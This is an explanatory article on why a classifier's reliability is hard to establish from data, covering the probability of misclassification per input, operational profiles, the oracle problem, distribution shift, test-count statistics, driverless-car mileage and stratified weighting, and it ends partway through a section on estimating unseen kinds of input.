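# Why the reliability of a machine-learned classifier is hard to establish from data: the oracle problem, density estimation and distribution shift

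## What a reliability figure for a classifier says

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "stop sign" or "speed limit", or medical scans into "tumour" or "no tumour". In a machine-learned classifier, a training procedure derives the sorting rule from examples that people have marked with the right answers, called labels. The rule usually consists of thousands or millions of numbers, which nobody can check line by line. People therefore judge how far to trust the classifier by running it on some inputs, counting the mistakes, and using that count to estimate how often it will be wrong on the inputs it receives in use.

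Establishing a reliability figure for a classifier from data depends on knowing which answers were right, how often each kind of input occurs in use, and whether future inputs will resemble the ones already collected. Software engineers call the difficulty of deciding which answers are right the oracle problem. For images or text, finding out how often each kind of input occurs means estimating a probability density over a space with thousands of dimensions. A change in the inputs between testing and use is called distribution shift.

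### Reliability as a probability

In *Chapter 1* of a 1990s handbook of software reliability engineering, Lyu gives the standard definition of reliability, the probability that software operates without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. NIST, the US standards institute, uses similar wording for AI systems, taken from an international standard, but that standard uses "ability" instead of "probability", and only a probability yields a figure. Lyu says a failure occurs when the user perceives that the program has stopped delivering the expected service. Engineers can measure use in program runs or transactions instead of hours, and for a classifier the natural unit is one input.

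A classifier's reliability is expressed as a probability, even though a trained classifier whose parameters stay fixed will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) explain why for ordinary programs in *Software Reliability and Dependability*. A program that fails on some input will keep failing on it until somebody removes the fault, but nobody can predict all the inputs to come or knows which of the untried ones would cause a failure. The uncertainty lies in the use of the program as much as in the program, so the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another.

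Engineers describe how a system is used with an operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, characterised this as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. Lyu defines it as the set of operations the software can carry out, each with its probability of occurring. For a classifier, the profile is the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in use.

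Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, put these pieces together in a measure they call the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi. It is the chance that the classifier gets the next input wrong:

pmi = ∫ I(x) · OP(x) dx

Here x is an input, and the integral runs over all possible inputs. I(x) is 1 if the classifier misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. OP(x) is the operational profile, written as a density, which is a function that describes how much probability lies near each point. The integral is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the classifier misclassifies. If the inputs are discrete, a sum replaces the integral.

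Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended this work in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, and they also read pmi as a long-run frequency. It is the share of inputs the classifier would get wrong in an endless series of independent draws from the profile. They present it as the counterpart of the probability of failure on demand, an older measure that engineers use for systems that act only when called upon. Littlewood and Strigini mention nuclear protection systems that must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands.

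Neither factor under the integral can be observed directly. To find I(x), an assessor needs the classifier's answer, which is easy to get, and the right answer, which the image file does not contain. The right answer has to come from an oracle, which is a person, rule, measurement or program outside the classifier that decides whether a given output is right. Some inputs may not have one right answer. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) points out that two cases with identical features can belong to different classes, because of chance or because the features leave out what would tell them apart. For such inputs, I(x) has to be a probability of error instead of 1 or 0, and even the best possible classifier will have a pmi above zero.

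OP(x) is hidden for another reason, namely that an assessor sees only a finite collection of inputs and not the distribution that produced them. Dong and colleagues tested an object detector on underwater images of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. If each value can take 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 470,000 digits, so any collection of real photographs leaves out practically all of those images.

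Knowing both factors perfectly for last year's inputs would still give only last year's pmi. A reliability claim is about the next input, so it also requires assuming that the profile will not change.

### A road-sign classifier in summer and winter

In an invented example, a classifier names the road signs photographed by a camera in a car. The images fall into three groups: clear days, clear nights, and snow at any hour. Suppose, unrealistically, that we know the classifier's error rate in each group and each group's share of the images.

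| Condition | Error rate | Usual share of images | Contribution to pmi | Winter share | Contribution to pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08% | 60% | 0.06% |
| Night | 1% | 18% | 0.18% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Snow | 20% | 2% | 0.40% | 10% | 2.00% |
| All images | | 100% | **0.66%** | 100% | **2.36%** |

With the usual shares, the pmi is 0.66%, or about one wrong answer in 150 images. Snow images make up 2% of the total but account for about 60% of the errors. In winter the pmi rises to 2.36%, more than three and a half times as high, although the classifier has not changed and its error rate on each kind of image is the same as before. Lyu noted the same effect in ordinary software, which does not wear out as hardware does but can become less reliable when people abruptly change how they use it.

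The change from the usual shares to the winter ones is a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the test data and that of the data encountered in use. This shift is mild because only the shares change. A new sign design, or a kind of snow missing from the test images, could also change the error rates within a group.

A small error in the profile affects the computed pmi more for some conditions than for others. If the assessor puts the share of night images one percentage point too low and the share of day images one point too high, the pmi is off by only 0.009 percentage points. The same error with snow in place of night makes it wrong by about 0.2 points, nearly a third of the whole figure. The profile therefore has to be most accurate for the conditions in which the classifier does worst. If those conditions are also rare, as snow is here, the assessor will have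 few images from which to estimate their share.

Reliability over n images is the chance of classifying them all without an error, which is (1 − pmi)ⁿ if errors on successive images are independent. For 100 images, this is about 52% with the usual shares and about 9% in winter. Dong and colleagues include independence in their definition of pmi, but it is doubtful for a moving camera. A car approaching a half-covered sign records dozens of nearly identical frames, and the classifier will tend to get them all right or all wrong. Errors then come in bursts, and the formula gives the wrong lengths for the error-free stretches between them. Counting each sign passed, rather than each frame, as one input would remove some of this error.

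### Accuracy, robustness and confidence

Developers most often publish a classifier's accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled inputs kept apart from training. Zhao and colleagues observe that using the error rate on such a set to estimate pmi assumes that the set is representative of the operational profile. They doubt that this assumption holds in practice. Developers tend to collect balanced data, with similar numbers of inputs from each category, because they want the classifier to do well on all of them and often do not yet know how people will use it.

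In the road-sign example, a balanced test set of 1,000 images from each condition would produce about 1 error by day, 10 at night and 200 in snow, for an error rate of 7%. A test set gathered over a summer, with the usual proportions of day to night but no snow, would give about 0.27%. Both figures come from correct measurements of one classifier, whose pmi is 0.66%. The balanced set is more useful, even though its figure is further from the pmi, because an assessor who knows how often each condition occurs in use can weight the three error rates to recover the pmi. The summer set cannot be corrected this way because it provides no error rate for snow.

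A classifier is robust around an input if its answer stays the same under small changes to that input, such as slight alterations to the pixels. Researchers have put much effort into measuring robustness because deep-learning classifiers often change their answer after alterations that a person would not notice. But robustness concerns whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that answers "dogs" to every input, which is perfectly robust but useless. They conclude that robustness can support a reliability claim only if the assessor measures constancy with respect to the true label, which again requires an oracle.

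A classifier can also be reliable without being robust. Suppose it fails under certain tiny alterations that cameras almost never produce. The altered inputs have almost no probability in the operational profile, so they add almost nothing to the pmi, even though they count as failures in a robustness test. If an attacker starts producing them on purpose, the profile changes, and so does the pmi.

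Many classifiers also attach a probability to each answer, for instance "stop sign, 95%". Detavernier and De Bock explain that the remaining 5% is the true chance of error if the distribution over features and classes that the classifier learned is also the distribution of the cases it is used on. They call this ideal unrealistic. The training data may be too few or unrepresentative, the model may rest on false assumptions (such as that features are independent given the class), or the distribution may have shifted. For example, the road-sign classifier could attach 95% to every answer on snowy images and still be wrong in one case out of five.

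Even a trustworthy probability for one answer can't replace a pmi, or vice versa. Detavernier and De Bock give the example of a patient, who cares little about a model's average performance and wants to know about her own case. Similarly, a driver in a snowstorm is not reassured by a pmi of 0.66% when the rate for her images is 20%. But a manufacturer deciding whether to put the classifier into a hundred thousand cars needs the average over all the conditions those cars will meet.

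The pmi also does not separate serious errors from minor ones. For traffic lights, Zhao and colleagues distinguish mistaking red for green, which is dangerous, from other confusions, which only degrade performance. An assessor can restrict I(x) to dangerous errors and compute a separate figure for them, but that figure still describes the classifier, not the car. Dong and colleagues stress that a learned model causes no physical accident by itself, and that a claim about the safety of the whole system needs an analysis of how braking, steering and any safeguards respond to a wrong label.

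### Where the question came from

Engineers wanted such figures long before classifiers learned from data. Hardware specialists could predict how often components would fail, but some left software out of the calculation. Lyu describes a military system that had to run for 100 hours on average between failures. The average predicted from hardware alone was 125.9 hours, but it fell to 11.9 minutes when engineers included the predicted software failures in two subsystems. Software reliability engineering developed to supply the missing software predictions, and the operational profile was one of its tools.

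Littlewood and Strigini explain why the older methods were hard to apply to software. A program's failures always come from design mistakes rather than worn parts, and failure-free operation in one setting is usually no reason to expect it in another, even a similar one. A learned classifier has both problems. Its inputs also have very high dimension, and in many applications there is no written specification that determines the right answer.

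Standards bodies have only begun to deal with this. *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, a technical specification from two international bodies, ISO and IEC, is to set out metrics and a statistical procedure. It was still a working draft in mid-2026; ISO and IEC opened the study of that draft on 27 May. A draft text hosted by the Bureau of Indian Standards still describes reliability in the old way, as operation without failure for an intended period under given conditions and operational profiles.

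Zhao and colleagues proposed one of the first methods for classifiers that uses both the operational profile and evidence about robustness. It divides the space of inputs into small cells and estimates an error rate for each. In trying it out they ran into obstacles that they took to be general, and they listed five "inherent difficulties" in the form of questions, which Dong and colleagues later reworded. In paraphrase:

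1. How can an assessor learn the operational profile accurately when inputs have very many dimensions and the available data cover the space thinly?
2. How can an assessor build an accurate oracle, for instance by extending the labels that people have already given to the training data?
3. Within a small region of similar inputs, which natural variations (in lighting, for example) occur, and how often?
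4. How can an assessor measure robustness within such a region at a bearable cost, when the inputs that change the classifier's answer are rare? Dong and colleagues add the matter of how to reduce the risk from those inputs.
5. Since no budget covers every region, how can an assessor choose a sample of them without bias and state the uncertainty that remains?

The questions about small regions arise largely because the method divides the space into regions. An assessor who draws images at random from actual use and has people label them doesn't need to do this or estimate a density, because the sample already follows the profile. She still needs an oracle, and she needs a system already in use, whereas the decision to deploy usually has to be made earlier.

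Dong and colleagues think the questions are easier to tackle for self-driving cars, where companies have recorded millions of miles of road tests. That seems right for the operational profile, but it is less clear for the oracle, since the recordings are not labelled with the correct answers. The list does not include change over time as a separate question, but both papers discuss it among their assumptions. They suggest re-estimating the profile from the stream of inputs during operation and adding a detector for sudden changes.

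## How many tests a reliability claim needs

Suppose an assessor has an oracle that labels every input correctly, and draws her test inputs independently from the true operational profile. She still does not know the pmi, because she has seen only some of the inputs the classifier could receive. The number of inputs she must test depends on how small a pmi she wants to claim and how much risk of a wrong claim she will accept.

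### Tests without an error

If the pmi is p, the chance of getting n independent inputs all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the road-sign example. This shrinks as n grows, so a classifier with a high pmi rarely gets through a long test without an error. To hold the chance of that to 5%, the assessor solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

To claim with 95% confidence that the pmi is below 1 in 1,000, she needs 2,995 inputs without an error, and for 1 in 10,000 she needs 29,956. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, round these to 3,000 and 30,000. For 99% confidence they give 4,600 and 46,000. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 50% more tests, but a pmi bound ten times lower takes ten times as many.

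The 95% describes the test procedure, which would pass at most 5% of classifiers whose pmi is 1 in 1,000 or worse. A classifier that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that also depends on how many of the classifiers tested were good enough. For example, if a developer submits only poor classifiers, every one that passes is poor.

If the assessor is willing to allow one error, she has to add the chance of exactly one to the chance of none:

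(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For a pmi below 1 in 1,000, the number of tests needed rises from about 3,000 to about 4,740. The table also gives the chance that a classifier better than required would pass.

| Errors allowed | Inputs needed | Chance of passing if pmi is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if pmi is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

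All three plans give the same protection against a bad classifier, but the one that allows no errors rejects about a quarter of the classifiers that are ten times better than they need to be. The assessor should choose a row before she starts, because adding tests after an error gives the classifier a second chance. If she plans 3,000 tests but is willing to add another 1,740 after a single error, a classifier with a pmi of exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

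Developers usually want to correct an error rather than allow for it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit on how much worse this can make the program, so the fixed program needs another long run without failures to establish confidence. They also found diminishing returns from testing and fixing. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures early, and the remaining ones take longer to find. Retraining a classifier can change its answer on any input, so the old test results are weak evidence about the new version unless the assessor has a separate argument for carrying them over.

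### Long runs without an error

With a pmi of 1 in 1,000, the chance of classifying 1,000 independent inputs all correctly is 37%, and for 3,000 inputs it is 5%. A camera that supplies ten images a second produces 36,000 in an hour. For a 99% chance of classifying them all correctly, the pmi must be below about 1 in 3.6 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take nearly 11 million labelled test images, all classified correctly.

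This calculation starts from a known pmi, which no test provides. Littlewood and Strigini therefore average over the values the failure rate might have. They begin with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible before testing, and revise it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. They work in hours of operation, but the same steps apply to inputs. After n inputs without an error, each possible p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of m more inputs without an error is

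∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If m equals n, this is just over one half. A classifier that has got 3,000 inputs right has about an even chance of getting the next 3,000 right, and a 9% chance of getting through 30,000. For 95% confidence in a run without errors, the assessor can look ahead only about 160 inputs. If the test contained one error, the chance that the next n inputs are free of errors drops to about one in four.

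Littlewood and Strigini concede that the uniform prior is unrealistic. For a classifier, it makes a pmi between 50% and 51% as plausible as one below 1%, which nobody would believe of a product close to release. So they also ask what an observer must believe before a short test to draw a strong conclusion from it. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another million. In one of their examples, she must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so the test has changed her opinion very little.

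### Life-critical software

The number of tests needed becomes impractically large for software that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At ten inputs a second, the probability of failure per input has to be about 3 in 10¹⁵. The mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. One failure is also too few for a good test. To keep the risk of rejecting a good system to 5%, and the risk of accepting one ten times worse to 1%, testers would need to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

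Testing faster than real time can help if the system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days. Classifiers suit this kind of testing because a computer can run through stored images much faster than a camera takes them. But somebody has to check the answers, which Butler and Finelli say often takes longer than running the program. If a person needs ten seconds to label an image, labelling the 11 million images in the camera example would take about 15 working years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini say that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests of ordinary software feasible. They say the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted.

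Another idea is to let several programs vote. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Nobody would have to run enough tests on the combination to demonstrate that rate. Butler and Finelli reject the independence assumption, citing an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when separate teams write the programs, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Classifiers probably have the same problem, since a sign half covered in snow is hard for any of them, and they may have learned from the same images. To find out how often they fail together, the assessor again needs to run enough tests to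 measure that rate.

Engineers can also reduce how reliable the software needs to be. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) describe how this happened at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The reactor's emergency shutdown software had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. Later testing supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

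### The mileage of driverless cars

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/p rule, with miles in place of inputs, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than that. *Driving to safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, used this kind of calculation and found that cars would have to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, who wrote the report, concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

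Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths over that distance, and a fleet 20% safer would cause about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by six or seven by chance, so the gap of 11 is only just wide enough for 95% confidence. The paper criticises such calculations for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

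Companies have since driven much further. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the 2024 American death rate of 1.20 per 100 million miles, the requirement is about 250 million miles if there are no deaths, and Waymo has driven that far. But its record does include a death if fault is disregarded. The federal crash reports described in *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* include a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025 and fell into the road, where another car hit him. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and any others would raise it further. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The comparison is also rough because Waymo's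 cars travel on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), whereas the national rate covers all roads.

Waymo's cars have already driven enough miles to test claims about less severe crashes. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its human benchmark, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. Clubic reports the 95% reduction as 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. The 95% upper bound on a count of 3 is about 8, which is still about 87% below the benchmark, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

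The benchmark is more open to doubt. Clubic reports that Waymo adjusts the injury figures for human drivers by 32%, because drivers do not report every minor crash. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing Waymo's cars with the average human-driven car, which is often old, mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works.

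Other studies, covering fewer miles, also found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, Clubic reports that the institute found a crash rate in Austin 4% higher than that of human drivers, so the average would have been a poor guide to that city. All these figures describe whole cars, so they do not give a pmi for any classifier inside them.

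### Starting from a belief

An assessor who has other evidence that a system is reliable might need fewer tests. Ordinary Bayesian inference would require her to say how plausible she finds every possible failure probability, which experts find very hard. Bishop and colleagues ask her to state only her confidence, 1 − x, that the failure probability is below some value y. They then assume the least favourable distribution of belief that fits this statement. Engineers call this approach conservative Bayesian inference.

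In their example, an expert is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 2,000 demands, so y is 0.0005 and x is 0.01. Before any testing, the worst case puts the 99% at a failure probability of exactly 0.0005 and the remaining 1% at certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495, or about 1 in 95. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst case drops to 0.000573, about 1 in 1,750. A system that always fails could not have passed any of the tests, so the worst case must now assign the 1% to a failure probability low enough for the system to pass all 50. The successful tests also reduce the probability of that case to below 1%. With a uniform prior, the same 50 tests would give a failure probability of about 1 in 52.

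Most of the improvement comes from the expert's belief. To reach 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.0005 by testing alone, she would need about 9,200 demands without a failure. With 90% confidence instead of 99%, the worst case after 50 tests is about 0.0013, more than twice as high. More testing can never bring the worst case below 0.0005 unless she also gives some probability to the system having no faults.

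Bishop and colleagues suggest that a very simple function, a simple design and formal verification of parts of the system could justify believing that it is fault-free. A learned classifier usually has none of these. It has millions of learned numbers and usually no written specification, so little of it can be formally verified. Where identical inputs can belong to different classes, the pmi cannot be zero anyway.

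Past success with the same training method might support a weaker belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started out ignorant should give it a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software. An assessor who has good results on earlier test data must count them as further tests and not again as a prior belief.

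### Tests that repeat one another

All these counts assume that the test results are independent. Ladkin and Littlewood list this as a condition for using their table, along with a constant probability of failure, perfect detection of failures, and test inputs distributed exactly as they will be in future use. Results from successive video frames are far from independent. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames last 100 seconds, and 100 seconds of faultless driving would not show that the pmi is below 1 in 1,000.

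Suppose the 3,000 frames show 60 road signs, with 50 frames of each, and the classifier gets either all the frames of a sign right or all of them wrong. The assessor then has 60 independent results. If all are right, her 95% bound on the error rate is 4.9%. In practice, the results for frames of the same sign will be only partly correlated. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With k = 50 and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames count as about 118 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 2.5%.

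A test without errors gives no information about ρ, because there are no errors to check for clustering. The assessor therefore has to choose what counts as one test from what she knows about how the images arose. Counting drives is even safer than counting signs, since the signs on one drive share the same weather and perhaps the same dirty lens.

Ladkin and Littlewood discuss an extreme case in which a client wants to rely on 100 million hours of failure-free operation of an operating system. Because an operating system keeps a memory of what has happened since it started, they treat everything from start-up to shut-down as a single input. The evidence is then the number of runs, however many hours they lasted. The same reasoning applies to a classifier that combines successive frames before it answers.

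### Using one test set many times

A test set also provides weaker evidence when developers use it repeatedly. If 20 versions of a classifier each have a pmi of exactly 1 in 1,000 and make errors independently, each has a 5% chance of classifying all 3,000 test images correctly. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer who reports only the version that passed will wrongly claim a pmi below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Real versions of one classifier tend to make the same errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but nobody can calculate its size from the final score.

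If the developer learns only whether each version passed, the assessor can account for repeated attempts by dividing the permitted 5% by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.0025 for n shows that the test needs only about 6,000 images, up from 3,000. This works even if the developer changes the classifier after every failed attempt.

The guarantee no longer holds when the developer can see which images the classifier got wrong. She may add similar images to the training data, or adjust the program until those errors disappear. This can improve the classifier on other inputs too, but the score on the old test set will improve more. In the extreme case, a program that has stored the 3,000 right answers passes every time, whatever its pmi. To support a reliability claim, the assessor therefore needs images that played no part in development, and a new set each time the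 developer has studied the errors on the last one.

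## Describing how the classifier will be used

Fresh test images support a reliability claim only for the kind of use they represent. If the product is not yet on sale, an assessor must predict how people will use it and choose or weight her tests to match. She can manage this if she can sort the inputs into named kinds, such as the day, night and snow images of the road-sign example, and estimate what share of the inputs each will make up.

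### Listing the kinds of input

In the procedure that Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Labs, published in 1993, the assessor first lists the types of customer who will buy the system, the types of user each customer has, and the modes in which the system runs. She then lists the functions people need in each mode and the operations the program uses to carry them out. She estimates the share of each item at every level and multiplies the shares along each branch to get the probability of each operation.

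CSIAC (2013), a US defence information centre, gives a later version in a handbook on software testing. The method begins with whatever can start an operation: a user, another system or the system itself. People who know each of these well list the operations, and independent reviewers check the list. The assessor then finds how often each operation occurs and divides by the total. In the handbook's example, a telephone company's billing program handles 154,286 bills of twelve kinds. Paid bills of residential customers without a calling plan account for 91,646 of them, or 59.4%. Overdue bills of business customers with an international plan account for 46, or 0.03%. About three in four random samples of 1,000 bills would contain no bills of this last kind.

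Multiplying shares can give the wrong frequency for a combination of conditions, as it does in the same example. About 20% of the bills go to businesses, 5% involve an international plan and 1% are overdue. Multiplying these shares gives about 16 overdue international business bills, but the table has 46. The product is accurate for the common kinds of bill but wrong by a factor of nearly three for the rarest, because business customers with international plans pay late more often than others. An assessor of the road-sign classifier would make the same mistake if she multiplied the share of night images by the share of snow images, since snow falls in the season with the longest nights. She needs to multiply the share of night images by the share of snow among night images.

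CSIAC counts two operations as different if the program processes them in substantially different ways. In Musa's (1999) example of a call-forwarding service, an answered voice call to a subscriber without a pager is a separate operation (with a probability of 0.18) because an unanswered call would set off further steps. This criterion doesn't help with a classifier, which runs the same calculation on every image. For estimating pmi, the useful kinds of image are those within which the error rate is roughly constant. The assessor has to guess at them from experience (darkness, snow, glare, a dirty lens) and check her guesses on labelled images. She can't divide the images very finely, because five kinds of weather, four of light, three of road and forty of sign already make 2,400 combinations, most of which will have few test images or none.

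Customers also differ. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, dealt with this at AT&T by splitting the profile into a configuration part and a usage part, which reduced the variety of customers to a manageable set of test environments. For the road-sign classifier, the configuration might be the camera and the country, and the usage might be the roads and the weather. Suppose half the cars go to a country with the usual mix of images, where the pmi is 0.66%, and half to one with the winter mix all year, where it is 2.36%. The average is 1.51%, which is too high for owners in the first country and too low for owners in the second.

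### Where the shares come from

CSIAC recommends using field data from an earlier release or a similar product, if available. These logs record what people did rather than what someone expects them to do, and may contain millions of entries. The assessor can also count the snow images in them without an oracle for the signs, because someone only has to see that it was snowing, and weather records may be enough for that.

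Logs still come from the old product. If its camera worked only above 50 km/h, they contain almost nothing from town streets. CSIAC also warns about filler operations, which some systems perform when otherwise idle. An equivalent would be a camera in a parked car photographing the same hedge for hours. A large log can also cover very few independent events. A 2% share of snow corresponds to about seven snowy days a year, so ten million images from one year measure that winter's share precisely but are little help in predicting the next winter's.

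A field trial uses the camera and software that will be used in deployment. CSIAC describes trials in which the future users operate the system at designated sites over an extended period, and considers them a good approximation to real use, though not a complete one. These trials also supply images for labelling. But the organisers choose the sites and dates, and a trial that runs from April to June will contain no snow in most countries. The drivers also know they are taking part in a trial.

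Where there are no field data, CSIAC suggests asking experienced engineers and users for estimates. It recommends the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Expert judgement costs little and is available early. Even good logs need it, because somebody has to adjust the old shares for new features and new markets. It is weakest on small shares, where an error matters most. Few people could tell from memory whether snow makes up 1% or 5% of the images a car records. It seems sensible to take the common conditions from logs and the rare ones from outside records such as weather statistics, and to ask experts mainly what will be different about the new product.

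None of these sources can fully allow for the effect of the product on its users. Littlewood and Strigini note that office software often changes the way people work, which changes the conditions of use. Similarly, drivers who come to trust a sign reader may be more willing to drive at night on roads they don't know. CSIAC estimates that building a profile for a small system takes one to two weeks of work, but acknowledges that there is little data on this. There is less experience with learned classifiers. In 2022, Dong and colleagues knew of only two recent studies that had tested machine-learned software with an explicit operational profile.

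### Why a training set is not a profile

Developers tend to balance the collection of images they train a classifier on, so the share of each kind of image in it reflects their choice rather than how often that kind occurs in use. This makes the collection a poor source for estimating the shares in use, even though developers often already have it and it is large.

Suppose a developer trains and tests a tumour classifier on equal numbers of scans with and without a tumour. It misses 10% of the tumours and raises a false alarm on 2% of the healthy scans, so its error rate is 6%. In a screening programme where 1% of scans show a tumour, its pmi is lower, at 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.1%, but its alarms are much less trustworthy. Among 10,000 screened scans, it finds 90 tumours and raises 198 false alarms, so 69% of its alarms are false, compared with about 2% in the balanced test. Training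 on balanced data can make this worse, because the classifier learns to treat tumours as common.

Balancing the categories can also unintentionally change how often other conditions, such as weather and lighting, appear in the data. If a developer searches for extra pictures of a rare mountain-road sign, she will probably collect more images with snow and more taken in daylight, because people tend to photograph mountains by day. Removing blurred or duplicate images changes these proportions again. A record of how the images were chosen would let an assessor correct for some of this, but often there is none.

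### Weighting the test results

When the profile and the test set contain the same kinds of input in different proportions, the assessor can correct for the difference by weighting. She divides the inputs into strata, which are groups such as day, night and snow, measures the error rate in each, and calculates

pmi = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … ,

where w is a stratum's share of the inputs in use and e is its error rate on the test images. For the balanced set of 3,000 road-sign images, this turns the raw error rate of 7% into 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.18 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.66%.

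Sampling error in the three rates makes this figure uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points either way. Three thousand images drawn at random from actual use would give an uncertainty of about 0.3 points, so the weighted figure from the balanced set is more precise, provided the shares are right. Most of its uncertainty comes from the day images, whose error rate is based on a single error and has a weight of 80%.

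The next table shows what happens if the share of snow images is wrong. The share of day images changes by the opposite amount, and the share of night images stays at 18%.

| Snow's share of images | pmi | Snow's share of errors | Errors in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.46% | 43% | 46 |
| 2% | 0.66% | 61% | 66 |
| 5% | 1.26% | 80% | 126 |

Estimating a share this small precisely takes many images. If an assessor finds 2 snow images among 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 0.2% to 7%, and the pmi could be between 0.3% and 1.7%. With 20 among 1,000, the interval for the share narrows to 1.2% to 3.1%, and the range for the pmi to about 0.5% to 0.9%. These intervals assume that the images are independent, but images from a few snowfalls are not. Because a single figure doesn't show this uncertainty, it is better to publish the pmi for several plausible shares,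 or a bound that holds for every profile within a stated distance of the estimate.

Weighting also assumes that each stratum has the same error rate in the test as in use. Suppose the classifier gets 10% of signs wrong in light snow and 50% in heavy snow, and light snow is three times as common in use. The error rate for all snow is then 20%. If the test set has equal numbers of both, the measured rate is 30% and the estimated pmi is 0.86% instead of 0.66%. Splitting the stratum would solve the problem, but each part would need its own share and its own test images. In the limit, each image has its own weight, equal to its density in use divided by its density in the test data, and these densities are much harder to estimate than shares.

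### Kinds of input not yet seen

A profile drawn from 10,000 recorded images leaves out any kind of image that was not among them. By the rule from the previous section, the share of any one missing kind is below 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But many kinds may be missing, and twenty of them at 0.02% each would add up to 0.4% of all images.

I. J. Good published a way to estimate this total in 1953, following a suggestion by Alan Turing. The assessor counts the kinds that occur exactly once in the data and divides that count by the number of inputs. If she has sorted 10,000 images into fine categories and 40 categories contain a single image, the estimated chance that the next image belongs to an unseen category is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

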